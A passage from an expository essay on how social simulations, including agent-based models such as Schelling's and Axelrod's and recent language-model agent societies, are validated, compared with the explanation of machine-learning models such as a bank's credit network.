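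| Intensive care could be the reason | Doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma |
| Intensive care was the reason | Records of who received it and how soon, and comparisons of similar patients who were treated differently |

Explaining the model helps only with the first claim. The last claim is the hardest to establish, because doctors choose whom to send to intensive care, and patients who look similar in the records may differ in unrecorded ways. A randomised experiment would avoid this problem, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to decide at random which pneumonia patients to treat at home. They proposed instead giving the prediction tool to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such a trial could show that the tool was safe and useful, but not how asthma affects a patient's risk.

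Experiments are easier for Anna's bank. The bank told her in its letter that missed payments counted against her, and it may want to know whether missing payments makes borrowers more likely to default. It could send payment reminders to a random half of its borrowers. If they missed fewer payments than the rest and defaulted less often, that would be evidence that missed payments contribute to default, although the reminders might have helped in some other way. If they missed fewer payments but defaulted just as often, missed payments would look more like a symptom of money trouble than a cause of default, even though they had helped the network predict who would default.

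## The same dispute over simulation models in social science

Anna's bank can send reminders to half of its borrowers and compare the two halves, but a social scientist who wonders why a city's neighbourhoods are segregated can't rebuild the city with more tolerant residents. Some social scientists instead build agent-based models, which are simulations in which many programmed individuals interact and produce a collective outcome. A few lines of code usually determine what each individual does, although some recent simulations use a language model instead.

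Critics say these simulations persuade people by looking plausible. If simulated residents sort themselves into neighbourhoods that look like Chicago's, viewers may conclude that the people of Chicago sorted themselves for the same reasons. Modellers reply that they at least state their assumptions explicitly, which people who theorise in words often don't.

### How mild preferences separate people

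The best-known example doesn't need a computer. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) used random digits to arrange 70 people in a line, half of them stars and half zeros. Each person wants at least half of their neighbours, the four people on either side, to be of their own kind. Starting from the left, each dissatisfied person moves to the nearest spot that meets this condition, and the others make room. Anyone made dissatisfied by these moves gets a turn in the next round.

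In Schelling's first example, 26 people were dissatisfied at the start. After two rounds nobody was, and the line had sorted itself into six solid blocks of between 6 and 16 people. The amount of separation can be worked out by counting. The 70 people have 540 neighbours between them, which is eight each minus 20 for the missing neighbours at the ends of the line. Each border between two blocks puts ten pairs of unlike people within four places of each other, and each pair counts twice, once for each person. Five borders therefore account for 100 unlike neighbours, and the share of like neighbours is

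(540 − 100) / 540 = 81.5%

Everyone had asked for only 50 per cent. Forty people have at least one neighbour of the other kind, and the other 30 have none.

A line in which stars and zeros alternated would have satisfied everyone except a few people near the ends. But when a star leaves a mixed neighbourhood, the remaining stars have one fewer neighbour like themselves, so they are more likely to leave too. The star's arrival elsewhere makes that neighbourhood more attractive to stars and less attractive to zeros. Schelling also considered people who would like two or three neighbours of the other kind but refuse to be in a minority. The blocks persist even then, because these people would keep moving towards the borders of their own blocks without crossing them.

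He found much the same on a board of 13 by 16 squares, where each person's neighbours are the people on the eight surrounding squares. At first, about half of each person's neighbours were of their own kind. In one outcome, the average rose to five-sixths for zeros and four-fifths for stars. Weaker demands can have a similar effect. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, describe a version in which people move only if fewer than a third of their neighbours are of their own kind. On average, three-quarters of a person's neighbours end up being of their own kind.

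### What the model leaves out of a real city

Schelling deliberately omitted two causes of segregation: organised discrimination, legal or illegal, and the economic process that separates rich from poor. He didn't claim that individual choice mattered more than either, and suggested that it might rank only third in social importance.

He also warned that people's motives usually can't be inferred from the overall pattern. The RAND Corporation's summary of an earlier version, *Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1969), lists this among the questions his models were meant to clarify. As in the greenhouse problem, several mechanisms could explain the same observations. Mild preferences, strong prejudice or discrimination by landlords could each produce the same segregated map, so neither the map nor the model proves how prejudiced the residents are.

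*The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of research notes, praises the model's beauty but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" the origins of racial segregation in America. The model alone can't show whether this is true. To find out how much individual preferences contributed to segregation in Chicago, researchers would need evidence about what residents wanted, who could get a mortgage and which landlords turned people away.

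### Arnold's test

In *What's wrong with social simulations?*, Arnold (2014) asks modellers how they know that a simulation represents its subject correctly. If they answer that it serves only a theoretical purpose, he asks why anyone should care about the results.

He thinks Schelling's model holds up under this questioning. It assumes that people will accept only so many neighbours from another group and will move when the number passes that limit. Researchers can investigate this assumption with ordinary surveys, and they needn't measure the limit very precisely, because the model gives much the same result over a wide range of values.

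The evidence that Arnold cites doesn't support the assumption. Research by Ingrid Gould Ellen suggests that residents respond to how they expect a neighbourhood to change rather than to its present mix, and that white residents' fear of ending up in an all-black area is an important factor. Arnold still considers the model useful because evidence could contradict it. This is a modest standard, since a city planner who wants to keep a neighbourhood mixed needs a model that has passed such a test. In a note he added in 2016, Arnold also worried that the model directs attention to separation when discrimination is the more important problem.

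His main target is Robert Axelrod's work on cooperation, published as a book in 1984. Axelrod used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Axelrod held two tournaments in which programs submitted by other people played the game repeatedly against one another. A very simple program called tit for tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Axelrod concluded that repeated meetings are necessary for cooperation to evolve, and that tit for tat is generally a good strategy in such situations.

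According to Arnold, modellers can make any one of Axelrod's conclusions fail by constructing a suitable variant of the game. The results also depend on the exact payoffs. Suppose two players meet ten times, and one always plays tit for tat. The table compares what the other player earns by also playing tit for tat with what she earns by defecting every time.

| Payoff to each when both defect | She plays tit for tat | She always defects |
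|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 5 + (9 × 1) = 14 |
| 2.9 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 5 + (9 × 2.9) = 31.1 |

Both rows are prisoner's dilemmas, but tit for tat is the better choice only in the first. Anyone applying the model to a real situation therefore needs to know the payoffs.

Axelrod applied the repeated prisoner's dilemma to the unofficial truces between enemy soldiers on the western front in the First World War. Nobody knows how to express the soldiers' interests as points in the game, and critics doubted that their situation was a prisoner's dilemma at all. The model also couldn't explain why truces arose on only some stretches of the front.

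Biologists made a more serious attempt with sticklebacks, small fish that sometimes leave their shoal in pairs to inspect a predator. In 1987 Manfred Milinski thought he had confirmed that each fish was playing tit for tat, turning back if its partner stayed behind. Ten years later, after a long controversy, he and Geoffrey Parker dropped the model in a new paper on the same behaviour. They considered it an open question whether the fish were cooperating.

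Arnold blames a research culture in which modellers took their next project from one another's models instead of from observations. He supports this with a survey by Heath, Hill and Ciarallo of 279 articles that presented agent-based models between 1998 and 2008. They define complete validation as checking both that a model's mechanisms resemble the real ones and that its results match real results. Of the articles, 65 per cent did not meet this standard. Only 44 of the 279 included information on where to get the model.

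Arnold infers that much of this literature is probably useless, which goes further than the survey. A model that passes one of the two checks has some connection to evidence, and figures that stop in 2008 can't describe current practice. He also accepts that some simulations are thought experiments, which don't need complete validation if they help answer a real scientific question. He thinks such cases are rare, and that science doesn't need a thought experiment for every conceivable variant of one game.

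### Easy to build, hard to understand

Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000), in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, examined the comparison with thought experiments more closely. In an ordinary thought experiment, we can see what follows from the situation we imagine, whereas in an opaque one the consequences follow from the premises but are not obvious. Schelling's 81.5 per cent, for example, follows entirely from his rules and a list of random digits, yet few people would guess it from reading them.

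A result that surprises its own author can feel like a discovery about the world. In *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, Bullock tries to explain why modellers in particular are tempted to treat simulations as sources of data. He draws partly on the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's remark that it is easier to build a machine that behaves in interesting ways than to work out why it does so. Someone who solves equations by hand usually has to understand them along the way. She might find that a strategy is stable whenever a is less than b, and she knows what both quantities mean because she chose them. A simulation of the same problem produces thousands of data points, which the modeller has to analyse to rediscover the relationship.

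At that stage her work looks much like experimental science, but she is experimenting on the program. Bullock gives the example of John Casti, who suggested finding out whether a Super Bowl result was a fluke by replaying the match many times in a football video game. The replays would show how often each team wins in the video game, which depends on how the programmers represented the teams.

A simulation's reliability depends on the theory behind it. A program that calculates whether a rug will fit in a room is reliable because nobody disputes the geometry. We have no comparable theory of whether the owners will like the rug, so Bullock wouldn't expect a program to predict that reliably. Simulations of societies tend to resemble the second program. Bullock still thinks they can help researchers develop theories, as long as nobody mistakes their output for observations.

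This kind of opacity differs from that of the bank's network, whose parameters came from training. Schelling chose every rule in his model and could state them all in a page or two, but he still had to move the counters to find out what would happen. Beisbart (2021) credits the philosopher Paul Humphreys with making opacity a central topic in the philosophy of simulation. Humphreys argued, roughly, that simulations are opaque because nobody can know all the computational steps between input and output.

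### Seven purposes

Part of the disagreement about Schelling and Axelrod comes from uncertainty about what their models were for. Some modellers now argue that a simulation should be judged only against a stated purpose, and they distinguish seven:

| Purpose | Example | What the modeller has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Election forecasts | Anticipate data that she doesn't yet know |
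| Explanation | How Balinese temples coordinate farmers' use of water | Show that plausible mechanisms produce the outcomes observed |
| Description | How staff at a water pumping station handle a crisis | Tie the model to evidence about that case |
| Theoretical exposition | How extremists affect opinion in a family of abstract models | Test general claims about how the mechanisms behave |
| Illustration | Schelling's model | Make an idea clear with an example |
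| Analogy | Axelrod's tournaments | Offer a useful way of thinking about something else |
| Social learning | Herders and foresters in Thailand modelling the land they dispute | Help a group understand one another's views |

Of the purposes a simulation model can serve, only prediction, explanation and description involve comparing it directly with evidence. A modeller whose model has succeeded at one purpose must justify it again before using it for another. For example, when farmers in the Cévennes in France asked to plan their land management with a simulation that researchers had built for a role-playing game, the researchers designed a new version with more accurate geography.

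The main risk with an illustration is that people will take it for an explanation because the output looks like something they have seen. Schelling's board resembles a segregated city, and nothing in the picture shows that the preferences were invented. Modellers can make the same mistake, since after working with a model for a long time they may begin to see the world in its terms.

Readers can also mistake an illustrative simulation for a prediction. In 1972 a group working for the Club of Rome published a simulation in which delayed responses to shortages and pollution could lead to a collapse in world population. The group wrote that its graphs were not exact predictions, but many people read them as forecasts and later mocked them for being wrong. The group was partly responsible, because it had also said that the model was good enough to be of some use to decision-makers.

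Models presented as predictive may not predict either. Social-simulation researchers cite a re-test of 40 econometric models, which they credit to a 1983 paper by the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff. 37 of the models failed completely on data that became available only after the models were published. Many had passed an earlier test on data that their authors had set aside, probably because the authors could see those data too, and either adjusted their models until they passed or published only the ones that did.

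### What the modellers reply

Joshua Epstein, a prominent builder of agent-based models, argued in a 2008 lecture that critics of modelling are modellers too. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic will spread is using a model that isn't written down, so nobody can inspect its assumptions or check that they are consistent.

Mayo-Wilson and Zollman develop this argument with an example from Kant, who claimed that if everyone broke promises when it suited them, nobody would believe promises any more. To simulate this, a programmer has to decide who finds out about a broken promise, how long they remember it, and how it changes what they expect from other people. Kant didn't address these questions, and the answers could affect the result.

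Modellers can still hide their assumptions from readers by not publishing the code. Arnold adds that a programmer who has to specify everything may invent details that nobody knows. He also points out that historians state their assumptions and test their claims against evidence without writing programs. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman accept that some of a modeller's choices will be arbitrary, but think it is better for her to know she has made them.

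Another reply is that a simulation can refute a general claim with a single counterexample. If someone believes that mild preferences can never lead to strong segregation, one run of Schelling's model can refute that belief, even though its residents are imaginary. The counterexample works only if the result comes from assumptions that person shares. If the residents separated only because the board had 13 rows, for example, that person could ignore the result.

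She could also make the weaker claim that mild preferences *usually* leave neighbourhoods mixed. One run can't refute that, so modellers have to show that separation occurs under many conditions. They have since tried boards between 40 and 90 per cent full, several rules for moving, and people who want between 35 and 50 per cent of their neighbours to be like themselves, and found strong separation throughout.

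A simulation can also provide a counterexample to conclusions drawn from other simulations. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put players of the prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where they interacted only with their neighbours and had no memory of earlier rounds. Some cooperation survived, although earlier work had relied on players who remembered past encounters. The result corrected the assumption that cooperation requires memory, but it also supports Arnold's complaint that conclusions from these games change with the details of the model.

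The third reply compares simulations with what people would otherwise use, often imagination. Galileo could imagine a ball rolling on a smooth surface and trust the result, because people have long experience of moving objects. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman argue that we have no similarly reliable sense of how whole societies behave. Societies contain many people with different beliefs, are affected by chance, and have customs that may differ from place to place.

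They illustrate this with a model by Elliott Wagner. The situation is like trying to learn a language from aliens who want to mislead us. If the language has only two words, "true" and "false", no meaningful communication develops, as most people would guess. With three words and a particular conflict of interests, one model of learning produces mathematical chaos. The aliens fool us for a while, then we catch on, then they fool us again, and nobody can predict when the next change will come.

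This is a good argument for using a simulation to check a philosopher's intuition about an imaginary society, but a weaker one for believing a simulation of a real society, because a program can be better than guesswork and still be wrong. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman think that validation is often unnecessary when the aim is to show that something is possible, but extremely important in fields such as epidemiology. They mention that American health officials asked three teams to work out what would have happened in Tajikistan's 2010 polio outbreak if a wider age range of children had been vaccinated. The teams could fit their models to the real outbreak and then change only the vaccination policy. One team found that the wider campaign would have made almost no difference.

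### The remedies they propose

Modellers have proposed several ways to make simulations easier to judge. The simplest is to state a model's purpose at the start, so that readers know whether to ask for new predictions, evidence about mechanisms or only a clear example.

Another is sensitivity analysis, changing the assumptions to see which results still hold. Schelling did some of this by hand. When he reduced the neighbourhood from four people on either side to three, the same starting line ended in ten blocks averaging 7 people, instead of six averaging about 12. When he removed about half of the zeros, the remaining zeros all gathered in a single block. People separated every time, but the size of the blocks varied. He could therefore defend the claim that mild preferences can separate people, but not a claim about how large the separate areas would be.

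The modeller still decides which assumptions to vary. Psychologists dispute that choice in a different kind of simulation, in which researchers generate artificial data to test statistical methods. Schimmack (2026), in *Simulations as Rhetorical Devices*, accuses the statistician Blake McShane of choosing conditions that favoured the method he preferred. According to Schimmack, that method performed well in a 2016 paper by McShane and colleagues because the artificial data satisfied its assumptions and violated those of the rival methods. Schimmack adds that a later study by other researchers found the method did less well under realistic conditions.

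Schimmack's blog post gives only one side. It contains no actual reply from McShane, and it ends with a confession that Schimmack made up for him by adapting a remark by the psychologist Daryl Bem. The post also quotes McShane and colleagues as saying that such methods are sensitive to departures from their assumptions, so they had not hidden this. Schimmack's general point holds even if he is wrong about McShane. A simulation in which a method's assumptions are true can show how the method works, but not how well it would do on real data.

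Modellers also recommend that models meant as explanations match several patterns at once. Many wrong models can reproduce one pattern, such as the share of like neighbours in a city. Fewer will also reproduce how fast neighbourhoods change, which residents leave first and how far they move. If one wrong model in five matched each of these four patterns by luck, and the matches were independent, only one in 625 would match all four. The patterns are likely to be related, in which case more wrong models would match them all. A modeller who knows the four patterns in advance can also adjust her model to fit them.

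The last remedy is standard documentation. Many modellers follow a template called ODD, short for "overview, design concepts, details", which begins with the model's purpose and then sets out its parts and rules. It serves some of the same purposes for simulations as the proposed disclosures would for machine-learning explanations such as the bank's letter. Modellers complain that the purpose is often stated too vaguely for readers to know how to judge the model. Arnold makes the more basic objection that validation isn't an explicit part of the template. A modeller could therefore complete every section, and describe exactly when her artificial residents move house, without saying whether anyone has checked that real residents behave that way.

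## Simulated societies built on language models, and how far the comparison goes

Schelling could state the rule his residents followed in one sentence. Since 2023, some modellers have used language models to determine what simulated people do. They write a short description of each person, such as a 40-year-old teacher who opposes a new road. A program sends it to the model with the person's stored memories and recent events nearby. The model generates what the teacher does or says next, the program updates the simulated town, and the cycle repeats. In the best-known example, Park and colleagues put 25 such agents in a small virtual town, where they kept daily routines, formed friendships and passed on news.

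These simulations respond to an old complaint that agents following a few if-then rules are too crude to represent people. They also combine the problems of both disputes, because the agents are as opaque as the bank's network and their output reads like human behaviour. An agent that argues against the road and gives its reasons is much easier to mistake for a realistic teacher than Schelling's stars and zeros are for residents of Chicago.

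### How researchers check these simulations

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that used language models to simulate people interacting. In 22 of them, subjective judgement was the only primary form of validation, and 15 of those had no other validation. Some researchers argued that the output resembled something familiar, such as an echo chamber. Others paid online workers to rate how believable the agents were, or had another language model rate them.

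Some teams did compare their simulations with data, but often on the wrong point. Simulations of social media usually aim to show how a platform's design affects its users, for example whether ranking posts differently would reduce polarisation. Researchers tended to check whether the agents' posts read like real ones, but how and when users react to one another matters more for that aim. Comparing these reactions can show where agents differ from people. When one team gave comments on a simulated Reddit an initial like or dislike, its agents followed the first vote more than people do.

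According to Larooij and Törnberg, none of the studies did the sensitivity analysis they needed, and most relied on a single run, partly because running so many language-model agents is expensive. A few teams varied their prompts or their agents' personalities, so the complaint is that nobody did this thoroughly. The review's search ended in March 2025, and the field has grown quickly since. But Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) drew on 74 studies from 2023 to 2026 and still call validation "a central methodological bottleneck" in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*.

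### The right outcome from the wrong mechanism

A simulation can reproduce an outcome without containing the mechanism that causes it in real life. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, because

log 3 + log 4 = log 12

A slide rule multiplies 3 by 4 by adding a length of log 3 to a length of log 4, which gives the right answer, 12. But most people don't multiply this way, so we can't use a slide rule to explain why a child makes mistakes in long multiplication.

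Zhao and colleagues grade simulations by how much the modeller has committed to, using an imaginary social network as their example:

| Level | What the modeller provides | In the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents post and reply while the researchers watch |
| 1 | A measurable outcome to reproduce | The agents' opinions form separate clusters |
| 2 | A hypothesis linking parts of the simulation to real causes | The feed divides users by promoting popular posts |
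| 3 | Evidence for the hypothesis | Opinions come from a real survey, and clustering falls when the feed promotes popular posts less |

Each level adds a claim that could be false. At level 1, the modeller can claim only that her agents can produce polarisation, which may be due to how she worded their prompts. If she then uses the simulation to predict the effect of a new ranking rule, she is assuming she has found the cause. Zhao and colleagues think early work often made this mistake. Researchers also treated evidence about single agents, such as their ability to remember facts, as support for conclusions about whole societies. The scale doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so a modeller could reach level 3 with very little.

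### When bullet points change a society

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how much such results depend on details nobody would consider part of the theory. Their agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The researchers gave every agent a description instructing it to be strategic and maximise its payoff, but varied whether they wrote it as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table.

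Against an opponent that always cooperates, an agent gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If it cooperates in a share c of the rounds, its average payoff is

3c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 2c

Agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. This is the largest difference possible, so the paragraph agents must have cooperated in almost every round and the table agents in almost none. When both players had the same format, agents with the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the paragraph.

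Those results came from GPT-5.2. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the agents saw the history of the game made little difference. A researcher could hardly have predicted any of this. Arnold complained that Axelrod's results depended on the exact payoffs, but payoffs at least represent something in the situation being modelled, whereas a bulleted list corresponds to nothing that soldiers in the trenches faced.

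Ye and colleagues therefore want researchers to run robustness audits, varying such choices and reporting which findings still hold. The audit should be stricter when the claim is stronger. A researcher looking for ideas need only show that a pattern doesn't depend on a single prompt, run or model. Claiming to have found a mechanism requires more checks, and recommending a policy requires the most.

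A simulation's sensitivity to its settings is not always a fault. In a second simulation, 100 agents discussed the regulation of AI on a social network. Showing them ten recommended posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2 to 56.8 per cent. Feed size may matter to real users too, so this result limits the conditions under which a finding holds but does not discredit it.

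A finding can pass an audit and still be false, because different language models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. Ye and colleagues recommend using audits to decide which findings are worth checking against reality.

### How much credit an account of a decision deserves

Researchers also use language models to predict individual decisions and give reasons for them. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving plausible reasons for it and explaining it, each of which needs different evidence. Correct predictions and plausible reasons don't show that a model has explained a decision, because an explanation has to identify something that actually shaped the decision.

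Wang discusses studies of gambling choices, in which a model might attribute a refusal to fear of loss. Suppose we give someone €100 and offer her a coin toss that wins €110 or loses €100. She refuses, as the model predicted, but she could be avoiding either losses in particular or risk of any kind. To find out which, we could offer her a choice between €100 for certain and a coin toss for €210 or nothing. The final amounts are the same, but she no longer has anything to lose. If she minds only losses, she should now take the toss, which is worth €105 on average. If she dislikes risk in general, she should refuse again.

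The model's account deserves more credit if it correctly predicts such a change and simpler alternatives don't. One alternative is a program that learns what the person chose and then attaches a familiar psychological term to it. A reasoning trace isn't enough, even if the model used it to reach its prediction, because it may be faithful to the model's computation and still misdescribe the person's thinking.

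A possible objection is that people's own reasons are no better. In one experiment, people gave convincing reasons for choices that the researchers had secretly swapped. Wang replies that this is why psychologists check verbal reports before accepting them, and that language models' reports should be checked too. A model that passed the coin-toss test would deserve credit for explaining that kind of choice in the people tested, but not for explaining decisions in general.

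### The case for exploratory use

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, defend using language models as stand-ins for human research subjects. They cite a test on 70 American survey experiments in which, by their account, GPT-4 predicted 91 per cent of the variation in average effects after adjustment for measurement error. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a separate agent. The agents predicted the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

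These results are impressive, but they concern people answering questions separately. They don't show that a thousand such agents would form a realistic society, and small differences between agents and people could matter a great deal once the agents interact. In one game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 points and receive the number they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, whereas people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.

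Anthis and colleagues recommend the method for now in pilot and exploratory studies, where missing a good idea can do more harm than pursuing a bad one. Zhao and colleagues describe a good example, in which Li and colleagues spent a year designing simulations with a university's emergency planners. The planners didn't trust the results as predictions, but when a simulation showed an evacuation incorrectly, they remembered what they knew from experience, such as the need for wheelchair ramps. This worked because they could recognise the mistakes, and a team new to emergency planning might not have.

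Taillandier and colleagues accept exploratory use of these simulations if the pattern appears in repeated runs, persists when the prompts are reworded and occurs with different language models, and if the study ends with a claim that researchers can test without the simulation. They are less strict about educational games, where agents mainly have to be engaging, but they still want safeguards against false information. They think these methods cannot currently support precise forecasts, such as predictions of election results.

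### What the two disputes share

When raters found the simulations in these studies believable, people treated that as a successful test. They did the same with saliency maps that looked sensible even when a network had learned nothing.

Both disputes also involve several mechanisms that can fit the same observations. Mild preferences and strong prejudice can produce the same segregated map, and three different models predicted the greenhouse records perfectly. Taillandier and colleagues argue that language models make this problem harder. A modeller who writes her own rules can list the candidate mechanisms and reject those that fail, but a language model's mechanism is hidden among its parameters.

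People can also misunderstand the purpose of either a simulation or an explanation. Simulation modellers now distinguish seven purposes, partly because people kept mistaking one for another. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Imperial College London's Covid-19 model, which governments used to choose policies. They report that later analysis found it may have been adequate only as an illustration. Anna could similarly mistake a letter describing the bank's network for advice on becoming a safer borrower.

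### Where the comparison breaks down

Schelling wrote his model's rules himself, so a critic should ask him for evidence that they are realistic. The bank's network learned its rules from data, and the critic should ask the bank to find out what those rules are. Simulations with language-model agents call for both requests, because the researcher writes the rules for who meets whom and the language model makes the agents' decisions. This weakens the modellers' defence that they at least state their assumptions openly.

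Fitted models are also better tested. The bank can set aside a fifth of its past borrowers, train the network on the rest and count its mistakes on that fifth. A social simulation often has only one history to match, which the modeller already knows. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) notes that language-model simulations of new phenomena often have no benchmark data or human baseline. Where data exist, the language model may have learned about the events in training. If a simulated world war produces the right alliances, the model may just be reproducing history books. The bank's advantage is smaller than it looks, however, because its test covers only the network's predictions, not the explanations of them.

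An explanation describes a model, whereas a simulation describes a society. If the bank's network discriminates against women, a faithful explanation has to show it, but a simulation is wrong if its managers discriminate more than real ones do. A simulation can also err in the other direction, because a language model trained to avoid stereotypes may portray half of Fortune 500 chief executives as women, when about 90 per cent are men. The comparison with social simulation is therefore closest when someone uses an explanation to draw conclusions about borrowers. It is weaker when the bank claims only that missed payments lowered the network's output, since that claim can be checked against the network itself.

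The bank can also test an explanation easily, by changing an input or a unit inside its network and running it again, whereas nobody can rerun Chicago to test a simulation of it. An untested explanation of a network is therefore harder to excuse than an untested simulation of a city. Testing is not always this easy, since Anna has no access to the network, and a company may change a language model without telling the researchers who use it.

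### Which remedies carry over

Most of the simulation modellers' remedies also work for explanations of a network, and some work better:

| Remedy | What the bank would do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | Say whether the letter describes the network or gives advice | Anna may still read it the other way |
| Vary the assumptions | Recalculate the scores with other baselines and settings | The bank chooses which ones to try |
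| Match several patterns | Check that the explanation predicts several kinds of change | It may fail on changes nobody tried |
| Document the model | Record the data, the training and the explanation method | Nobody can list the learned rules |

Matching several patterns is useful, as the two job-and-guarantor models show. They had the same Shapley scores, but an explanation that also had to predict the output for applicants with only a job would have to distinguish them.

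Simulation modellers can borrow from machine learning in return. Taillandier and colleagues propose a null comparison that replaces the language models with agents that don't interact. These agents choose at random but make each choice as often, on average, as the originals did. If the same polarisation appears, the original agents' conversations probably didn't cause it. Taillandier and colleagues also suggest hiding the agents' stated reasons from human judges, who would see only votes, movements and payments, so that eloquent agents have no advantage.

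### The economists' argument about unrealistic assumptions

Economists have debated since the 1950s whether a model's assumptions need to be true. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (Mullins, 2020) and *Artificial Intellect and Methodology of Economic Science* (Dubovik and Dmitriev) both compare that debate with the one about interpretability. In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a model only by how well it predicts what it is meant to predict. On that view, nobody needs to look inside the bank's network if it predicts repayment well. Many language-model simulations would fail even this standard because they have no record of successful predictions.

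Mullins borrows a simple reply to Friedman from the philosopher Dan Hausman. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably. By Friedman's reasoning, a buyer who has taken a test drive would learn nothing useful by opening the bonnet. But a test drive can't cover every condition in which she will use the car, and inspecting the parts may help her judge how it will perform in the others. Similarly, we need models most in situations where we don't yet know whether their predictions are right.

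An example from Friedman's field supports Hausman. The Phillips curve described a past tendency for inflation to be high when unemployment was low. According to *Gears vs Behavior*, this pattern broke down in the 1970s after central banks pursued more inflation and people came to expect it. Inflation and unemployment were then both high for several years. Edmund Phelps and Friedman had already published simple models of the mechanism behind the curve. The pneumonia model's link between asthma and survival could have broken down in the same way.

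The philosopher Julian Reiss still defends a version of Friedman's view. He argues that if true models are more useful than false ones, we can ask for usefulness directly, and if they aren't, we don't need their truth. He also points out that it is hard to establish causes from statistics, since one standard method requires researchers to know all the other causes already. But the bank has to choose a network before the next recession, when it can't yet test how useful the network will be. As a compromise, Mullins suggests looking for true mechanisms because this often helps people build models that work.

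Economists also have a version of the robustness audit. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni separate a model's core claims about causes from assumptions that only make the mathematics easier. Paul Krugman built a model of why economic activity concentrates in certain places, and later researchers got the same result with more general versions of its mathematical assumptions. This makes it more likely that the result comes from the core claims, but it can't show that those claims are true. The bank could likewise check whether missed payments remain the most important factor under different baselines.

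But economists can tell which of their assumptions are convenient because they wrote them down. A neural network has no readable list of assumptions, so examining how it works requires an explanation method. Mullins notes that the method then needs its own justification, much as a car buyer who hires a mechanic has to know whether the mechanic is any good. The bank can at least test its method on networks whose behaviour it already knows, such as one it trained without income as an input. Economists can't test their models this way because they have no economy whose workings they already know.
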